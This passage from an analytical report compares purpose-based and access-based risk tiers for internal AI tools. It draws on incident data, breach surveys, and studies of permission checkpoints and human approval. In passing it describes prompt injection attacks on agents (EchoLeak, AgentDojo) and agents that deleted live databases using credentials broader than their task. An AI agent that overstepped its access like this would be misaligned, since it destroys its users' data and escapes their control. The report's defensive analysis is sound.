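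The maker of the underlying model might still have to report, because a separate rule covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but argues that future incidents may not be reportable.

### Incident counts and breach surveys

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Human editors check each submission, which makes the entries fairly reliable but favours English-language news and cases that attracted attention. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. The total therefore depends heavily on how incidents are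 collected.

Few of the recent entries in the AI Incident Database involve internal tools. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation make up the largest group, with 27. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those are about criminals using AI. One entry that does involve an internal tool concerns an AI agent at Meta, whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. If the advice caused the exposure, limiting what the agent itself could change might not have helped.

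Atherton warns that these groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so 11 out of 148 is not a rate. Neither database can include a leak that a firm has kept secret.

Breach surveys can include some of those leaks. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), from IBM, which sells security products, covers 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Such gaps were also common across the whole sample, where only 40% of organisations said they used access controls on AI models and data.

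A rough calculation suggests that the controls still made a difference. Attacks on AI hit one in five of the 602 organisations, or about 120, of which about 110 lacked controls and 10 had them. In the whole survey, about 360 lacked controls and 240 had them. The attacks therefore hit about 30% of the organisations without controls and 4% of those with them. The true gap is probably smaller, because a firm that has just had an AI breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate, and the two questions may have been worded differently.

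IBM also found that the causes often included familiar weaknesses, such as vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. The survey can't show how likely a firm is to have a breach, since every firm in it had one.

Breaches involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for other breaches and $4.99 million overall, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026). If both groups come from the full survey, these averages imply that nearly half of the breaches involved AI. "Involving AI" must then cover much more than attacks on AI tools, so the $630,000 difference is not a good estimate of the cost of a compromised assistant.

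The yearly report from Verizon, the telecoms company, draws on far more cases. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48% of breaches, and for the first time attackers got in more often by exploiting software vulnerabilities than by using stolen credentials. Both findings make flawed code and weak suppliers look more dangerous, but the figures don't separate AI tools from other software from suppliers, or AI-written flaws from human-written ones.

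### NotPetya and SolarWinds

AI tools have been widely used for only a few years, so ordinary business software is a better guide to how serious the harm could be.

In 2017, attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, Ukrainian accounting and tax software. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. By common estimates, about 80% of Ukrainian firms used the program. On 27 June, the attackers used a backdoor in its updates to deliver NotPetya, destructive software that spread by itself through company networks, including those of multinationals with an office in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion, ten times the $1 billion figure in SB 53.

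In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, which went out from March. The attack became public only in December. The White House counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers then broke into, or roughly 0.6% of the customers that may have installed the backdoor. The attackers were spying, so the cost is hard to estimate. The analytics firms BitSight and Kovrr put insured losses at $90 million, which excludes the government's costs and the value of the stolen information.

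An accident can spread just as widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

If M.E.Doc and Orion had been AI systems, a purpose test like the one in Annex III would probably have put M.E.Doc in the lowest tier, and Orion too in most organisations, because neither decided who got a loan or a job. Both attacks worked because customers trusted the supplier and installed its updates. Many coding assistants update the same way, and an attacker could use one to move from one supplier to the next, because its users write software for other companies. M.E.Doc's users were mostly accountants, who could not have passed the attack on that way.

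The $10 billion in damage from NotPetya is harder to apply to coding assistants. M.E.Doc only gave the attackers initial access, and most of the damage came from NotPetya's ability to spread through networks by exploiting a Windows flaw and stealing passwords. An attacker who altered a coding assistant would need a similar way to spread to cause damage on that scale. Criminals who sell credentials also have little reason to destroy their victims' computers, whereas NotPetya's creators set out to do so.

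Detection was faster in the Cursor incident, where the altered extension was available for 11 hours. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out any attack that nobody has noticed yet.

### Three questions about the incidents

We can judge whether the label mattered in each incident by asking what label the tool had, whether the checks for a higher-risk tier would have prevented the incident, and whether ordinary security practice would have.

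The public accounts of these incidents do not give the tools' risk tiers, and many firms may never have assigned any. In IBM's survey, 68% of breached organisations had no policies to oversee AI use or manage tools that staff adopt without approval, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. Verizon reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%.

The duties US agencies have for high-impact AI are a useful test of whether the low-risk label mattered, even though most of the victims were private firms. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and a fail-safe where practicable, offer appeals, and let the public give feedback. None of these duties specifically requires anyone to list the credentials a tool holds or the data it can delete.

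The impact assessment covers the tool's purpose, its data, its costs and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Operators learn how to interpret the output and act on it. Appeals help people harmed by a decision, but an appeal could not have saved PocketOS's database.

The history of the rules probably explains this focus. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces them to a decade of advocacy that led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Biden White House. The advocates were worried about unfair automated decisions, so they had little reason to write rules about access tokens.

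Three of the duties might have helped. Training must cover how to manage the risks, so it might have discouraged Samsung's employees from pasting in source code. Monitoring must cover the security of the AI's functions and detect changes in how people use it, so it could reveal that a tool's access has grown. A fail-safe could include a delay before deletions, which Railway did not have for requests from programs. However, small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer approves them. The agency must still apply the duties to these pilots where practicable. Lemkin's short trial of Replit would have been a good candidate for this exemption.

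A higher label would change more in the EU, because Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their behaviour. That requirement is relevant to EchoLeak, but it probably would not have prevented the flaw, since Microsoft already had strong reasons to look for such weaknesses and missed this one.

The table gives a rough judgement for each incident, using the American duties for the higher tier. None of the tools has a publicly known risk label.

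| Incident | Would a higher tier's checks have stopped it? | Would ordinary security practice have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung uploads | Possibly, through staff training | Partly, by blocking uploads |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Unlikely | No, because the control itself failed |
| EchoLeak (no known loss) | Unlikely | Not by customers |
| Public screenshots | Possibly, through monitoring | Partly, by restricting what agents can publish |
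| Cursor | Unlikely | Probably, by removing credentials from stored records |
| Amazon Q | Unlikely | Probably, with a narrower token |
| Nx | Unlikely | Mostly, by delaying updates |
| Drift | Unlikely | Mostly, with narrower tokens |
| LiteLLM | Unlikely | Mostly, by delaying updates |
| Replit | Possibly, through a fail-safe | Probably, by keeping the agent away from live data |
| Kiro | Possibly, through a fail-safe | Probably, with a second person's approval |
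| PocketOS | Possibly, through a fail-safe | Probably, with a narrower credential |

Ordinary security practice would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the damage in eight of the twelve cases. A higher risk tier might have helped in five, but it is not the more reliable remedy in any of them.

These judgements benefit from hindsight. After an investigation has identified the stolen token, it is easy to see that one with narrower access would have helped. Several of the Drift victims were security companies, which know ordinary security practice well. The last column therefore shows which known measures could have worked, but a typical firm might well not have had them in place.

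### The case for blaming the label

A low-risk label can contribute to harm without appearing in any account of an incident, because it influences which tools people review. Suppose a firm has 200 AI tools and one security reviewer, who can examine 40 a year. If she starts with the 60 tools in the higher tiers, she will take a year and a half to reach the lowest tier, and by then the first tools may need another review. A coding agent with an administrator's credentials could go unreviewed for years if it were rated low-risk.

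Risk labels can also influence budgets. A manager who has to choose between monitoring a hiring tool and a coding assistant can cite the hiring tool's higher risk rating as a reason to choose it. IBM found that fewer than half of organisations were actively securing accounts that belong to software rather than people, such as those that agents use. That is consistent with labels influencing budgets, but firms may neglect these accounts whatever software uses them.

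Low-risk labels also reduce the evidence that could show they were wrong. OMB does not ask about a security authorisation when an agency reports code generation on the collective list, and providers of low-risk tools have no duty to report under Article 73. Few public cases of harm are therefore likely to be attributed to a label, even if labels were causing real harm. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that the labels are harmless.

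### The case against blaming the label

The opposing argument is that the labels are correct and the failures are security failures. A summariser that makes no decisions about people is accurately rated low-risk on that basis. Security teams have known for decades that a token with too many permissions is dangerous, and they don't need an AI risk tier to recognise it. Thousands of organisations installed M.E.Doc and Orion updates without finding the backdoors, even though neither product had an AI label that could have misled them.

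Rating every tool high would also cause reviewers to miss most of the important ones. Suppose a firm has 1,000 AI tools, 50 of which make important decisions about people, and its reviewers can examine 50 tools a year. With tiers based on purpose, they can examine all 50 of the important ones. If every tool has the same high rating and the reviewers choose at random, they will examine only two or three of them. They will also reach about 5% of the tools with dangerous access, but that gain is small compared with missing nearly all of the important tools. In practice, the reviewers would probably try to cover all 1,000 by reducing the review to a form that people sign without reading.

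This argument explains the known incidents better. The stolen tokens, unlimited credentials and missing approvals were all security problems, and a higher American rating would not have required anyone to look for most of them. The argument is also a convincing reason not to rate every tool high.

But this assumes that the security team reviews a tool's access regardless of its AI risk rating. A firm could test this by comparing how recently it reviewed the permissions of AI tools rated low-risk and of ordinary software with similar access and no AI rating. If the AI tools had gone longer without a review, the label would be a likely reason. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

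## Would classifying tools by their access work better?

Rating AI tools by their access would identify some dangerous ones that rating them by purpose misses. But nobody has shown that access ratings predict incidents, and the strictest scheme gives almost every internal tool a medium or high rating. There is better evidence for limiting what every tool can reach, whatever its rating, although much of that evidence comes from companies that sell AI tools or access controls.

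An access-based rating depends on what a tool can read, what it can change, where it can send data, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It works best when the firm also considers what the tool is used for. A tool that ranks job applicants might have access to only one folder and still keep people from getting jobs, so a firm that looked at access alone could rate its risk too low.

On an access test, the invented meeting summariser's rating would have risen between January and June, although its purpose never changed.

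### How the ARC framework rates a tool

Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* in July 2026. The framework scores AI systems on twelve dimensions, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The table shows what earns the lowest and highest scores, and how they scored a code autocomplete tool and a decision support system that advises a person who then decides.

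| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Autocomplete | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it live | 1 | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Carries out transactions | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Other companies' systems | 1 | 1 |
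| Blast radius | One user | The whole organisation or the public | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs many agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions | 1 | 2 |
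| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | External paths | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **14** | **17** |
| **Average** | | | **1.17** | **1.42** |
| **Rating** | | | **Medium** | **High** |

A tool is high-risk if it scores 3 on anything or is fully autonomous, meaning the user can only watch. It is low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything. Most other tools are medium-risk.

Liu and colleagues also put the line between low and medium at an average of 1.5. Both examples average less than that, so averaging alone would have rated them low. Under the actual rule, autocomplete is medium-risk because it may access confidential source code and retains information from earlier in the session. Decision support is high-risk only because some of these systems use regulated data, such as medical or financial records.

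The case against averaging is strong. Suppose a tool can permanently delete a firm's records but scores 1 on the other eleven dimensions. Its total is 14 and its average is 1.17, the same as autocomplete's.

Apart from the separate rule on autonomy, a tool's rating is its worst score. The average never affects the result, because any tool that averages above 1 must have at least one score of 2 or 3, which already takes it out of the low tier.

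For coding assistants, Liu and colleagues add four deployment models, each with the tier they expect:

| Deployment model | What the assistant does | Expected tier |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggests code but can't run it or change files | Low |
| File-level agent | Changes files and runs commands that only read, with approval | Medium |
| Autonomous multi-step agent | Works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals | Medium to high |
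| Production-connected agent | Reaches live, cloud or regulated systems | High |

These models separate tools that Article 6 of the AI Act treats alike. But they only help users check whether they have chosen the right autonomy level, and aren't part of the calculation. For autocomplete, they also contradict the worked example, which came out as medium. A firm would normally get medium too, because its own code is nearly always confidential.

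### What ARC gets wrong

Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that two people may score the same tool differently. No study seems to have tested whether tools with higher ratings cause more incidents.

One of the paper's examples shows how uncertain the scoring is. The paper defines transaction agents as systems that can carry out financial or commercial actions, and its table gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. Yet it gives the example agent a 1 for action authority, the score for a tool that can only read or advise, and rates it medium. A stricter reader of the same table would probably rate the agent high.

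The framework is also very strict. Four of its seven example types are high-risk as scored: autonomous agents, decision support, physical systems such as robots, and agents that use outside tools. Autocomplete, knowledge assistants and transaction agents are medium-risk, and no type is low-risk. Any of those three would score a 3 and become high-risk if a firm gave it regulated data or a way to send data outside the firm, so all seven types could end up with the same rating.

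Almost no internal tool could be rated low-risk, because access to internal data alone scores a 2. The summariser, search assistant and help-desk tool at the invented insurance broker would all be at least medium-risk, and high-risk if they could open customers' medical claims.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this could discourage useful tools. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that developers who learn of a danger early can build protections against it. They also expect that tools built without regard for governance standards will not survive once the law becomes stricter.

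The reply is convincing about averaging but barely covers the burden of putting many tools in the top tier. Controls for that tier include validation by an outside body, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and sometimes board approval. These may suit a surgical robot, but for a summariser that can open medical claims, blocking its access to the claims would be quicker and safer.

Suppose a firm has 100 AI tools and a full review of each top-tier tool takes ten working days. If classifying by purpose puts five tools in the top tier, their reviews take 50 working days. If classifying by access puts 60 there, the reviews take 600 working days, or nearly three years for one person. The firm would have to hire more reviewers, delay most of its tools or shorten the reviews. Delays can also weaken security, because employees who can't get an approved tool may use a personal account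 instead.

Access ratings also depend on someone knowing what a tool can reach. At PocketOS, an honest administrator would probably have written that the coding agent worked in a test copy, where mistakes were easy to reverse. That answer would have been wrong, because a forgotten credential on the computer gave the agent wider access.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by how easily someone can reverse them. The classes run from reading records to changing permissions and creating further agents. They correspond to the systems that banks already use to manage access, so an examiner can compare the stated classes with the agent's real permissions and recorded actions. This check is more reliable than a questionnaire, though it could still miss a credential in a forgotten file. The scheme also excludes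 data theft through security flaws, so it leaves out much of the danger from a tool that can only read.

Access ratings also deal poorly with flawed code. ARC's autocomplete example gets the lowest score for blast radius because its suggestions have no effect until a programmer accepts them. But an accepted suggestion can end up in a product that hundreds of hospitals use. Liu and colleagues include insecure code in a list of 20 risk factors for coding assistants, but their formula for the tier does not include that list.

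### Multiplying the risks instead

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a scheme that gives more credit for partial improvements. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), a firm scores four factors and multiplies them:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact

Criticality is how much the firm depends on the system, and impact is the most harm that one plausible failure could do. The document mentions a five-point scale, but its scoring table runs from 1 to 3, so the highest possible product of the four factors is 81. A tool that suggests marketing copy scores 1 on every factor, for a result of 1. An agent that can change the rules on who may access live systems scores 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, which is 54, although the document gives 48.

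If the firm reduced that agent's permissions from 3 to 1, its result would fall to 18. In ARC, the agent would remain high-risk if any other dimension scored a 3, so its owner would get no credit for the improvement.

Multiplying the scores can hide a single severe danger. A tool with a 3 for permissions and a 1 for everything else scores only 3 out of 81. In practice, wide permissions should also raise the impact score, but the result would still be only 9, near the bottom of the scale. The document gives no cut-offs for low, medium and high, so two firms could give a tool the same score but put it in different tiers.

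The Cloud Security Alliance also rates some tools lower than ARC would. Its examples of low-risk systems include a coding assistant for software that isn't safety-critical, reasoning that developers will review and test the code. The studies of programmers give reason to doubt they will. The Alliance also gives a low-risk rating to a "tightly sandboxed" agent that sorts an employee's inbox and drafts replies. The agent can read both confidential mail and messages from strangers, which gives it two of the three abilities an attack like EchoLeak needs. The rating is reasonable only if the sandbox stops the agent from sending anything out.

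Even for low-risk tools, this scheme requires firms to limit who can use or modify the tool, protect its data, set rules for acceptable use and do basic testing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) recommends fast approval for low-risk pilots that have these controls.

### Keeping the tiers and securing every tool

A simpler answer is to keep purpose-based tiers for the harms they were designed to prevent, and to apply a short list of security controls to every tool:

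- Narrow permissions, so that the tool can reach only what its current task requires.
- Short-lived credentials, which expire before a thief can make much use of them.
- Code review, by a person and a scanner, before anything a coding assistant writes goes into use.
- Logs of what the tool did and of changes to its permissions.
- A fresh review whenever its access changes.

Most of these appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies want organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many firms already ignore that advice, and it doesn't explain how a firm should decide that a task is low-risk.

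The main advantage of universal controls is that they still work when the rating is wrong. If PocketOS's credential had worked only on the test copy, the agent could not have used it to delete the live database, regardless of how anyone had described the agent's purpose or access.

Short-lived credentials would have helped more against the Cursor attacker than against the altered LiteLLM package. The session records that the attacker copied were mostly from 2025, so any credentials in them that expired within a day would have been useless by October 2026. The LiteLLM package, however, collected credentials as it ran and could have passed them on while they still worked.

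### Do the controls work?

The best experimental evidence concerns narrow permissions. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) put a checkpoint between AI agents and the software they use. The checkpoint compares each action with a written policy and issues a short-lived credential for it if the policy allows it. They tested the checkpoint on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 simulated prompt injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel and office work.

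The checkpoint cut the attacks' success rate from 33% to zero against agents running GPT-5.4, and from 46% to 5% against those running the older GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were meant only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on actions can't prevent. Others got through gaps in the policy.

An ordinary firm may get worse results than these. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao knew the benchmark's tools and tasks when they wrote the policies, whereas a firm's staff will ask for things that nobody planned for. The researchers also ran each test only once and have not yet tried attackers who adapt to the defence. Still, the checkpoint doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so there is good reason to expect a large benefit outside the laboratory.

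Survey evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, surveyed 205 security leaders and senior technical staff. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, 76% of organisations whose AI systems had too many permissions had experienced an incident, compared with 17% of those that kept permissions to a minimum. Of all respondents, 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get.

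Permissions probably explain only part of the gap between 76% and 17%. Firms that limit access carefully are likely to be careful in other ways, and a firm that has just had an incident is more likely to conclude that its tools had too much access. The gap is large enough that permissions seem likely to have some effect, but Teleport's claim of 4.5 times as many incidents does not show how much a firm would benefit from changing its permissions.

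Human approval of each action, a common safeguard in coding agents, did badly in the largest test. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

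The testers had no code of their own at stake, so programmers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. But its usage data suggest that real users don't examine most requests closely either, since they approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people do use judgement when the questions are rare and important.

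Firms should therefore save human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a live database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, and add that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Even Anthropic, which wants to replace most approvals with its automatic check, advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

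### What the controls cost

The checkpoint that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested used negligible computing time, with each step taking less than 0.2 milliseconds. The bigger drawback was that agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, with success rates 2 to 7 percentage points lower when nobody was attacking them. At a firm whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day, that would mean 20 to 70 more failures a day, each of which somebody would have to notice and deal with.

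People also have to set up the controls and keep them current. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in an isolated environment as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A firm can manage that for one coding agent, but will find it much harder for 100 tools from 40 suppliers, and its administrators may grant wide permissions to stop complaints.

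Approval requests also take up working time. Anthropic reports that teams using the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes than teams that don't. If the requests caused the whole difference, they would reduce a team's potential output by a fifth. The reduction is probably smaller, because teams that adopt new features early may be more productive anyway. Users already avoid the requests when they can, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

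Slow reviews can hold up whole projects. SecurityBrief US reports a survey in which more than two-thirds of delayed AI projects stalled for at least a month and nearly 30% for four months or longer. The survey's report attributes the delays mainly to controls on AI in settings with sensitive data and regulated processes. The figures cover only delayed projects and don't separate delays caused by basic controls from those caused by full reviews.

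If the basic controls take one day per tool, the firm in the example would spend 100 days applying them to its 100 tools. Full reviews of the five tools that make important decisions about people would add another 50 days. The total of 150 days is a quarter of the 600 that the access-based tier would require, and every tool would get some protection.

### Reviewing a tool when its access changes

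The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with wide access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. The firm checks the agent's permissions only when installing it. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and so gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

ARC and the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme both call for a new assessment after a significant change. But somebody has to recognise the change as significant, and at the firm with the meeting summariser nobody did. Having the permission request start the review would be more reliable. Before an administrator could connect the summariser to the staff's mailboxes, someone would have to answer the four questions about what it could read, change and send, and which of its actions nobody could undo. This would take a few minutes for most requests,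 and only a worrying answer would lead to a longer review.

This would have caught the changes in April and June. It would not have caught PocketOS's problem, because nobody requested the access that the agent found. To catch that, a firm also has to search its computers regularly for stored credentials and remove any that no longer need to be there.
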